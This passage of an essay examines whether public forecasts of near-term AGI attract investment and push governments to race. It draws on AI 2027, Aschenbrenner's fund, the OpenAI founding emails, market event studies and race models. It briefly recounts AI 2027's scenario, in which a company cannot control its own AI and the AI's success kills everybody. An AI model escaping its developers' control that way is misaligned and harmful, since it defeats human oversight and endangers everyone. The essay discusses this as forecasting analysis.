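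Anthropic has also argued, in a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI. It warned that authoritarian governments could use the best models to automate repression, and said America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. This is close to Aschenbrenner's starting point. Democracies could lead and still slow down if their lead is big enough or China slows down too, but in practice the argument for leading and the argument for slowing down weaken each other. A reader who takes the danger of Chinese victory seriously will want to be very sure of the lead before giving any of it up.

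### Does the forecast fulfil itself?

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, objected to *AI 2027* soon after its release. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argued that its authors made their future look inevitable by stressing their forecasting records and telling a smooth, detailed story. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found *AI 2027* depressing. Huang wanted the authors to show where people could change the outcome, but in her reading they left it to a narrow committee vote, so that a couple of people decided the fate of humanity.

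Huang and her interviewer also argued that prominent forecasters help to make the future they describe. If enough venture capitalists expect a technology to win, they invest in it, and their money helps it win. Predictions about the next Pope, by contrast, had no influence on the cardinals.

*AI 2027* anticipates the objection in a footnote, which says that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. It emphatically denies doing so: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". There is no good reason to doubt that this hope is sincere, but we can't infer from it what readers will do with the forecast.

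Ana's forecast can show why. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 30% if she says nothing. If she publishes a probability, investors respond, and every 10 points in her forecast add 2 points to the true chance. Publishing 30% would raise the true chance to 36%, so she would be wrong. The accurate forecast is 37.5%, because 30 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 37.5. If her forecast instead alarms voters, and every 10 points subtract 2 points from the true chance, the accurate forecast is 25%. Her motive is the same and her forecast is accurate in both cases, but publishing it makes AGI by 2030 more likely in the first and less likely in the second. An outsider couldn't tell which had happened from her sincerity or her later record.

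Kokotajlo told Huang that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and doubted that his team had enough influence to do so. He said the team would offer a positive vision later, which people would understand better once they had seen where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to having a few powerful people influence events privately. Huang thought he probably underrated his influence, and wondered why the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast together with its recommendations. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, which supports her view of his influence. But waiting would have delayed the warning, a serious drawback if the team was right that there was little time.

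Her complaint about inevitability is strongest when applied to the work's form. Kokotajlo told Sun that events were extremely unlikely to happen exactly as in the scenario. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave an example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The scenario had to give the AI particular goals, and as he recalled, the team put only about 10 or 20% on the ones they chose. A story can also leave out several events that are each unlikely, even when at least one of them will probably happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, any of which would delay AI. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but the most likely single story still contains none of them.

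Kokotajlo's remedy was to have more people write scenarios, so that readers could compare many possible futures. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he described stories as a complement to numerical forecasts, which he encouraged everybody to make too. Writing a story can reveal consequences that a probability wouldn't. During a rehearsal for *AI 2027*, for example, players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, which nobody on the team had been thinking about before. These made treaties easier to verify, but they also let the president test his officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Until other scenarios are written, though, readers of a single vivid story have little to compare it with.

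### Does it read like an investor pitch?

In August 2025 the blogger SE Gyges reviewed *AI 2027* and called it OpenAI's funding pitch. According to Gyges, OpenAI had taken in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and was trying to raise $40 billion more. Gyges argued that existing products would probably never justify such spending, so investors needed to believe that future research would produce something enormously more profitable, and that *AI 2027* described exactly that. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion by October 2027 and has annual revenue of $191 billion.

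Gyges thought Kokotajlo had absorbed OpenAI's view of the future so thoroughly that he could no longer see outside it, like someone who leaves a church but keeps most of its beliefs. Gyges did not claim that Kokotajlo and his co-authors were deliberately promoting OpenAI. Kokotajlo had left the company over safety and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Gyges's explanation is hard to test, because almost any former insider who expects rapid progress fits it, including one who has good reasons to expect it.

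The plot is also an odd pitch to investors, because OpenBrain can't control its own product, most of the public dislikes the company, and its success kills everybody in the ending the authors found more plausible. But an investor can believe the revenue chart and dismiss the rest, just as Karnofsky's imagined friend heard only that AI would be powerful.

Kokotajlo himself told Sun he feared that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their pitch decks to raise money and then go faster, and that the thought kept him up at night a bit. He published anyway for two reasons. He thought companies would find some justification for what they already wanted to do, so his scenario made little difference to their fundraising or behaviour. He also thought the benefits of having more people think about the danger far outweighed the harm. He said it would be silly to tell everyone on a bus heading off a cliff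 not to mention it in case the driver accelerated.

His first reason applies better to companies than to investors. A chief executive who already wants to build AGI may only be rationalising, but an investor looking at a pitch deck hasn't decided yet and might care that independent authors with good forecasting records agree with the company. Whether publicity actually brought in money also depends on what else investors could see at the time.

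Aschenbrenner had a more direct financial interest. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter, then a manager at an agricultural robotics company, pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Kannegieter thought this called for intense scrutiny of the argument. Aschenbrenner had been open about his interest in AI stocks. He mentioned in the series that his heavily leveraged bet on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023 had gone well.

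A financial stake can make a forecaster more or less careful, depending on when it pays out. Basch and Kokotajlo's team will settle their $100 bet by what AI can do at the end of 2028, and neither side can win it by persuading the public. A forecaster who holds shares in a chipmaker can profit as soon as other people start to believe the forecast, and can sell before anyone learns whether it was true. Aschenbrenner could still be sincere, since a person who expected AGI by 2027 would want to own such shares. His investments show confidence in AI's near future but provide little reassurance that he wasn't exaggerating it.

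### Does it supply the premise for a national race?

Kannegieter was more worried about governments than about investors. He argued that if leaders think a contest for superintelligence will decide their country's survival within a few years, they can rationalise almost anything to win it. They might nationalise AI companies, keep out foreign researchers or ban some large models, and so damage the collaboration that would make AI safer. He compared this to the Cold War, when fear of communism destroyed careers at home, and the theory that countries would fall to it like dominoes led the United States into Vietnam.

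His objection relied partly on the forecast being wrong. He thought AGI would probably take much longer, because language models couldn't reason and lacked the data to learn how. He cited ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which people averaged 84% and the best model scored 43% in July 2024. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model. He can no longer cite ARC as evidence that AGI is far away, though high scores on puzzles don't prove that it is near.

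Kannegieter's remaining point is that even an accurate forecast can lead to bad decisions if officials conclude that they have no time to examine the alternatives. He agrees with the people giving the warnings that the world isn't ready for AGI, but they hope a near date will make governments use the remaining time well, while he expects governments to panic.

Gyges made a related charge against *AI 2027*, despite its ending. In the story, only American AI has any chance of being safe, so keeping AI safe and beating China become the same goal. Gyges thought Alexander's lively rewriting had made this worse, because readers would remember the spies and stolen models longer than the argument about safety. Gyges wrote that readers broadly took the scenario as a recommendation, whatever the authors intended.

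Much of the plot points the other way. China would like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats get nowhere, and American fear of losing keeps the dangerous model running. Another participant in the discussion replied that Washington had been preoccupied with competition against China for over a decade and would have seen AI in that light anyway. This is a good reason not to blame *AI 2027* for inventing the rivalry, but a weaker defence of its presentation, because authors who know that their readers already think this way can expect them to notice the Chinese spies first.

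The same reply works less well for Aschenbrenner. *Situational Awareness* says that America must win, so readers who come away believing this haven't misread it. Aschenbrenner would answer that the race is real and that describing it accurately is the only way to survive it. If he is right about China's abilities and intentions, Kannegieter's Cold War comparison misses the point. If he is wrong, his essay encourages a competition that the United States could have avoided, and Chinese officials who read it may start to behave as he predicted.

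### Does it take attention from present harms?

Some problems with AI don't depend on any forecast. Language models invent facts, which is usually called "hallucination", and lawyers have submitted briefs citing cases that never happened. Kannegieter noticed that Aschenbrenner mentioned "hallucination" only once in 165 pages. Kannegieter thought that faith in rapid progress discouraged work on such problems, because people who expect the next model to solve everything have little reason to study what is wrong with the current one. He wanted companies and public funders to put these problems at the centre of their research.

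Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, had made a broader argument about critics in 2021, when he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. For instance, a company boasts that its advertising system can control what people buy, and a critic warns that the company can control what people think. The critic has accepted the boast without checking it, and now repeats it to people who distrust the company and might otherwise have doubted it. Vinsel thought that such critics also neglected the duller problems that technology actually causes. He borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" from another historian, David Brock, for problems that would be nice to have compared with those real ones.

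On this view, a warning that AI will outsmart humanity by 2027 helps AI companies because it presents their product as the most powerful thing anyone has ever built. Vinsel explains well how a false claim can survive and even spread through criticism, but the argument can't show that a particular claim is false. The advertising critic was careless because the evidence for the boast was poor, so readers still have to examine the evidence about AI. In Todd's comparison of forecasts with later progress, the general public had underestimated AI, which suggests that recent warnings were not simply adding to an exaggerated picture. Kokotajlo and colleagues also did more than repeat companies' claims. They published their own models, which allowed Johnson to find the fault in one of them.

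The charge about attention also assumes that future and present harms compete for a limited supply of it. They clearly do in some places, since an official with one afternoon to spend on AI has less time for invented court cases if some of it goes to superintelligence. The public's attention may have more room to grow. Sun thought that too few people were thinking about AI at all, and she admired *AI 2027* for starting a conversation, although she doubted many of its predictions. She suspected that the disagreement was partly a matter of taste. Some people welcome more ideas in circulation, including wrong ones, while others would rather the public heard only what experts had carefully checked.

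## Whether publicity has brought in money and sped up development

Claims that AGI is near can bring it closer only if somebody acts on them who would otherwise have acted later or not at all. This is hard to check. Suppose Ana starts a company and publicly predicts AGI by 2030, and a week later an investor, Victor, buys $100 million of its shares. Several different things may have happened:

- Victor had already decided to invest after trying her product, so the prediction changed nothing.
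- He would otherwise have put the $100 million into another AI company, so the prediction only moved money around within the industry.
- He bought the shares from one of Ana's early employees, so her company has no more to spend than before.
- He would otherwise have waited a year to see whether customers came, so her company got its money a year early.

Even if the money arrives early, Ana has to find something useful to buy with it. If chipmakers have already sold everything they can make, she can get chips only by outbidding another buyer.

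People can also attract investors by arguing that AGI is possible or dangerous, without giving a date. Most of the evidence from before 2017 concerns such arguments. It is more directly relevant to Karnofsky's worry that listeners hear only that AI will be powerful than to whether people should publish timelines.

### DeepMind's first investor

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when very few investors besides Peter Thiel took AGI seriously. Thiel paid for an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted, and according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met him there and secured his backing. Business Insider, relaying the *New York Times*, adds that after a year of preparation, Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house intending to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. He told Thiel that the best players understand the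 different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although both pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

Other writers also say Yudkowsky played a part in this. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that he helped connect DeepMind with Thiel. They may all be relying on the same few people's memories, but nobody seems to dispute the introduction.

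Thiel's money was important to DeepMind. When Google bought the company in January 2014, his Founders Fund owned about 27% of it (4.5 million of 16.4 million shares), according to Pulse. Hassabis owned 21%. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor with an interest in AI safety, joined only in later rounds and owned about 1%.

It is much less clear that Thiel invested because he expected AGI soon. Legg had published a forecast centred on the late 2020s, a fairly short timeline for 2010, which Thiel could have read, but the pitch Hassabis remembers was about chess. Hassabis spent a year preparing to impress Thiel, so he would probably have found another way to reach him without the conference. If Thiel had refused, though, DeepMind might have waited a long time for another investor, because there were so few candidates. The conference could have saved DeepMind anywhere from a few weeks to more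 than a year.

The conference was also more than a warning. Hagey reports that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, influenced Thiel's early AI investments, and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. The conference put people who wanted to build AGI in a room with a rich man who might fund it, which is an unusually direct way to attract money, unlike a blog post giving even odds of AGI by 2030.

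### The emails about founding OpenAI

The lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman made many of the OpenAI founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. These emails are the best evidence on whether publicity has brought in money and sped up development, because the founders wrote down their reasons before they knew how things would turn out.

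On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the project's mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

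Altman reasoned, without mentioning a date, that AGI was inevitable and that the wrong company was ahead. Google had owned DeepMind for sixteen months by then, and Hagey reports that Altman and Thiel had been discussing DeepMind's progress. Thiel's investment in DeepMind may therefore have helped lead to OpenAI by creating a rival that its founders feared.

Musk did give a short timeline in an email in February 2016. He thought the chance that DeepMind would create "a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied the same day that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. Three days after his first email, Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, to raise the pay OpenAI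 was offering recruits, or OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

Musk had a short timeline and spent more because a rival might get there first, much as advocates of restraint fear. But his estimate was private and seems to have been his own. The emails can't show that he would have spent less if nobody had ever published a forecast.

OpenAI's founders used publicity deliberately. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. According to an account OpenAI published in March 2024, the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in all. The announcement also seems to have raised researchers' pay. Altman heard on launch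 day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI increased its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

OpenAI's early openness about research was partly a way to recruit. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the archive warned Musk that giving AI research away might make the world more dangerous, and linked to an essay by Scott Alexander. Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

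Donors to OpenAI's nonprofit could not expect a share of its profits, so belief in the importance of AGI presumably explains much of the $135 million they gave. OpenAI soon needed far more, and wrote in December 2024 that it had come to realise its structure would have to change to attract enough capital. Microsoft had a commercial reason to supply OpenAI that didn't require a view about AGI. By September 2016, Altman was already negotiating a draft agreement under which OpenAI would get $60 million of computing for $10 million and advise Microsoft on what to offer its cloud customers.

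### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman gave a partial account on Twitter of where his interest in AGI came from, which he had not explained in his first email to Musk. He wrote that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post as reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman also said that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone would discuss the subject, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

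Altman's account of his own decision is credible, and other accounts support what he says about DeepMind. His claim that Yudkowsky did *most* to accelerate AGI is less reliable, because judging it would require comparing Yudkowsky with the people who invented the methods. Altman may also have been teasing. Yudkowsky regards the launch of OpenAI as a disaster and had been blaming people like Altman for humanity's likely extinction, so telling him that he had caused it would work as a joke even if it were untrue.

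Altman's word "critical" is also vague. Yudkowsky might have persuaded him that AGI was possible, or frightened him about what Google would do with it. Yudkowsky could have done either without giving a date, and he refused to name a year. Altman's remark is fairly strong evidence that warnings about AGI drew in at least one person who then tried to build it, but weak evidence that publishing a short timeline would have the same effect.

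### Short timelines and scaling laws

One participant in the 2021 LessWrong discussion of the advice Taylor had received thought that talk about short timelines had "some effect" on research into scaling laws, that this research had some effect on OpenAI's decision to scale up aggressively, and that OpenAI's decision accelerated progress by "a decent amount". Scaling laws describe how a model's errors decrease as developers give it more computation, data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They let a company estimate how much better a much larger model would perform before paying to train it.

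The last two steps are plausible. Scaling laws are an obvious reason to build larger models, and companies copied OpenAI once the larger models worked. The first step is weak because the participant named no researcher who began studying scaling laws after reading about timelines. The participant also presented the whole chain as an opinion.

OpenAI's history offers a little more evidence. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that large clusters of computers helped but were less important than ideas. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, its leaders spent a lot of time trying to envision a plausible path to AGI and realised in early 2017 that it would take far more resources than they had imagined. This reasoning about timelines led them to look for money. It happened at about the time of the Asilomar conference, after which Pace and Taylor noticed people becoming frightened.

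The timing fits several explanations equally well. Outsiders' alarm may have influenced OpenAI, OpenAI's researchers may have caused that alarm, or both groups may have been reacting to the same results, such as AlphaGo's. MIRI's leaders are rumoured to have taken their timelines from Dario Amodei, who later helped to write OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. That would mean the laboratory influenced the forum, but the evidence for the rumour is poor.

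### Aschenbrenner's fund

In 2024 Aschenbrenner published his *Situational Awareness* essays and started a hedge fund of the same name, so people could act on his timeline by investing with him. The fund's premise was that AI would be "the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade" (Buchwald, 2026, *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*). Aschenbrenner had no experience as a professional investor, but by October 2025 the fund had $1.5 billion (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*).

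Reports differ on how large the Situational Awareness fund later became. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, puts its peak at $45 billion in capital. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the *Financial Times*, gives a figure of "more than $20bn" under management before the summer of 2026. Roytburg also reports that the fund lost 67% in July and had $10 billion left. If investors neither added nor withdrew money that month, the fund began July with about $30 billion (10 / 0.33).

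By March 2026, 93 investors had put about $1.76 billion into the main fund, according to its regulatory filings. Gains account for most of the rest of the figures above, so none of them is the amount that the essay brought in. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* gives a return of 270% after fees for the first five months of 2026. The fund also borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Roytburg cites.

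Some of that $1.76 billion would have gone into AI anyway. The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They already knew about AI companies. The essay may have persuaded them to invest more, or to invest in memory chips and data centres instead of software, but nobody has published what they would otherwise have done with the money.

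Much of what the fund bought also came from existing shareholders. When it bought shares in SK Hynix, a memory-chip maker, on the stock market, the money went to the sellers. SK Hynix benefits only indirectly, since a higher share price lets a company raise more by issuing new shares. The fund's private investments could have supported development more directly. It backed a chip start-up, MatX, and by November 2026 held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. The stake had grown to that value, so Anthropic may have received much less for it.

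The fund could influence prices beyond its own purchases, because other investors studied its quarterly filings for clues about what to buy. Its influence was most visible when prices fell. In July 2026 traders began to worry about how much companies were spending on AI infrastructure without clear returns, and memory shares fell by about 30%. Rivals worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Its banks demanded more collateral, so Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a larger fund, then bought most of his remaining listed shares at more than 10% below the market price. A source told Fortune (2026) that Jane Street, a trading firm, lost roughly $15 billion that month as the fund's troubles pushed prices down.

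If the fund's selling lowered prices, its buying had probably raised them. Much of that force came from borrowed money, which any confident investor can use, whatever the reason for the confidence. And money that arrives because of a forecast can leave in a hurry, as AI companies trying to sell new shares that July would have discovered. (By November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch, with new borrowing.)

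### A fear that one author found unfounded

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why people worried about AI safety were trying to convince the public that timelines were short. The commenter expected that an investor who believed the timeline but didn't much care about extinction would rush to put "briefcases full of cash" into the AI race.

The corresponding author of a paper on the subject replied that they had worried about this before publication but didn't feel that their fears had come true. They gave several reasons:

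- Very few people sincerely believe that AI will soon be able to impose a worldwide dictatorship and aren't scared by it. Investors who say that timelines are short usually mean that AI companies will multiply their revenue a hundredfold in five years.
- Venture capitalists who believe this tend to fund start-ups that build products on top of existing models, because most venture firms are too small to invest in the leading laboratories.
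- The author noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price when the paper came out.
- The largest investors, such as Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, probably think they have better information than any paper could give them.

This is useful testimony from someone who had expected to find harm, though the author admitted that the people who got in touch were not a random sample. The first reason is less reassuring than it sounds, because fear has not reliably kept people from building or funding AI. Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of superintelligence, yet he raised a fund to invest in companies that help build it. OpenAI's founders also feared AGI when they started their laboratory. The start-ups in the second reason pay the leading laboratories to use their models, so some of that money still reaches the laboratories.

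Nvidia's share price doesn't provide much evidence either. Suppose the company is worth $3 trillion and its price typically moves by 3% a day for unrelated reasons. A one-day jump would stand out only if it were unusually large, say 6%, which would add $180 billion to the company's value. If a paper caused investors to buy an extra $1 billion of shares, the effect on the price could easily go unnoticed.

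### What happens to markets when a new model comes out

Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging over many events, because the random movements partly cancel. With 30 events, the 6% in that example shrinks to about 1.1% (6 divided by the square root of 30). There are enough AI model releases to do this, but there aren't 30 comparable essays.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at its current price, so it falls when the price rises. These bonds have no direct connection to AI, so a change in their yields may mean that investors are changing their minds about the whole economy.

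Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after a correction for testing many bonds, so a change this extreme would be quite unlikely if releases had no effect. In a window of 30 days on either side, the p-value was 0.13, which is unconvincing.

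Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users when the first general AI system will appear. The median answer moved earlier around 17 of the 30 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.040 for the longer one. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that financial markets respond to AI timelines.

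The fall in interest rates is puzzling, because people who expect to be much richer or dead in the future have less reason to save, which should push rates up. In the simplest economic model, the fall means that a typical release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points less each year, or that it lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points, and either would be an odd effect of faster AI progress.

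Other explanations are consistent with optimism about AI. One is that the gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people who save most of their income and want safe places to put it. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author question the pessimistic reading. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Kung and colleagues suggesting that good news about AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

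*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) casts doubt on the connection with timelines. Björkegren added models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47. Yields fell around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average was roughly zero. Forecasts of AGI had moved similarly around both kinds, and he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date closer and those that pushed it back. He also calculated that an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's results would mean that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the average yield was only about 4.25%.

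*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts American companies by how closely their share prices had recently moved with AI, then compares how the shares of the most and least exposed companies performed around each release.

| Study | Releases | What changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30, all closed | Government bond yields | Down by more than 0.1 points for some bonds |
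| Björkegren | 24 closed | Long-term government bond yields | Down by about 0.1 points |
| Björkegren | 23 open | Long-term government bond yields | Up by about 0.1 points |
| *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* | 29 from leading developers | Return on exposed minus unexposed shares over three trading days | Up by 1.1% |
| *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* | 36 from other developers | The same | Up by 0.3% |

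Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in Nvidia's share price or in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They looked at periods of up to twelve weeks, and ordinary price swings over that time would hide a gain of 1%.

In all three studies, the news was a product that people could try. A release may affect the Metaculus forecast and investors separately, even if no investor cares what Metaculus users think. The changes in yields also don't bring much money into AI by themselves. A company that borrows $10 billion at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower saves $10 million a year, which won't bring AGI noticeably closer.

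### Products, revenue and forecasts

The main rival explanation is that investors were responding to working products, growing revenue and better test results, and would have spent the money whatever anyone predicted. The order of events supports this. Neither Moravec's forecast nor Andy Jones's post about the overhang started a boom, but Google turned towards scaling after GPT-3. Aschenbrenner raised his fund after ChatGPT came out, when potential backers could test the technology themselves.

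In July 2026, traders sold AI shares because they doubted that spending on AI would earn enough, even though well-known forecasters were shortening their timelines that year. This also suggests that timelines were not the main support for share prices, which should have held up better if they were.

Revenue doesn't fully explain the investment, however. As Gyges pointed out, OpenAI was spending far more than it took in, so its investors were paying for what they expected it to become. They could have formed that expectation by extrapolating from sales growth, by trying each new model, or by reading an essay about AI in 2027. Most of them probably did all three.

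Publicity may also work only in combination with a product. Some invented figures show why this makes its effect so hard to measure. They give the amount that investors put into AI in a year:

| | No impressive product | Impressive product |
|---|---|---|
| **No public talk of short timelines** | $1 billion | Nobody knows |
| **Much public talk of short timelines** | $2 billion | $100 billion |

Without a product, the talk adds only $1 billion, which is roughly the lesson of Moravec and Jones. With a product, it adds $100 billion minus what the product would have attracted without the talk. If that figure is $95 billion, the talk brought in $5 billion, and if it is $60 billion, the talk brought in $40 billion. The figure is unknown because there has never been a world with ChatGPT and its successors in which nobody famous said that AGI was near.

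Some evidence doesn't fit neatly into either category, even in principle. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete are test results, but people also extrapolate them to produce timelines. An investor who buys chip shares after seeing METR's chart is responding both to a measured fact about existing products and to publicity about where they are heading. Many investors could not say which of these persuaded them.

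The OpenAI emails suggest that investment memos would be better evidence. Investment firms usually write these before committing a large sum, giving their reasons and the price they are willing to pay. Memos from 2023 to 2026 would show how often firms cited AGI forecasts and whether their valuations of companies depended on them, but most are still confidential.

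## Whether publicity makes governments race or prepare

A government whose leaders believe AGI is near can prepare for it or race to build it first. Preparing includes testing new models, writing rules for companies and reaching agreements with rival states. Racing means funding its development and removing rules that slow domestic companies. Most governments do some of each, and some measures serve both purposes. Tighter security at AI laboratories, for example, keeps dangerous models away from criminals and protects a national lead.

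### Teams that trade safety for speed

The best-known theoretical argument that information makes a race more dangerous comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
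- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, "enmity", is 1 if the team would hate losing as much as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't care who wins.

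Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.6. The weaker team can score at most 0.6, by abandoning every precaution. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of about 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the gap were only 0.05, the leader's safety level would fall to about 0.05, and the chance of disaster would be 95%.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The last case is the easiest to solve. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases lowering s adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and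 the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. A higher μ means that skill counts for more, compared with cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
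| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones gamble, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. The danger comes instead from races in which the top two teams are close when all capabilities are public. Which of these is worse depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters, so it doesn't follow that a team should always hide its capability from its rivals.

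A timeline is different from the information in this model, which doesn't include how long development takes. The numbers in the table would be the same if every team needed twenty years instead of five. A forecast such as "even odds by 2030" is an estimate of when some team may succeed, and people can't learn from it which team is ahead.

The reasoning behind a timeline can also show a team how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote why a team might not know this already. In 2013, organisations knew what resources and skills they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. A convincing argument for the scaling hypothesis would have changed that, because a company with huge data centres would have learned that it was strong and a small group of theorists would have learned that it was weak. In the first row of the table, teams learning their own capability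 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, even though no team has disclosed anything about itself.

Publicity can also draw more teams into the race. In the model, when e and μ are both 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. If alarm about DeepMind helped to create OpenAI, as the founders' emails suggest, the effect of adding teams may be the most relevant part of the model.

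*To regulate or not* (2019) models time directly, as the number of rounds of work needed to reach the goal. Being careful lowers a team's payoff in every round and slows it down. When only a few rounds remain, the prize for finishing first is large compared with anything a team gains or loses along the way, so teams have more reason to be careless. However, only careless teams face the risk they create in this model, so it fits a company ruined by its own faulty product better than a disaster that harms everyone.

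### How much a small lead matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a number, m, that sets how decisive a lead is. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

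Two states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains a state little even in a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In their main example, the switch happens at m = 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

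They also suggest a connection with timelines, since states that expect rapid progress, or feel certain about the important technical facts, probably believe that small leads are decisive. A public forecast could then make a race more dangerous even if it revealed nothing about anyone's capability.

The predicted date of AGI may have little effect on whether governments race. If America reaches AGI in March 2030, China follows in April, and AI improves slowly afterwards, the one-month lead hardly matters. But if AGI makes AI research fifty times faster, as the fictional Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, a one-month lead soon equals about four years of research at the earlier pace. An official who reads that story has a stronger reason to race than one who reads only the date.

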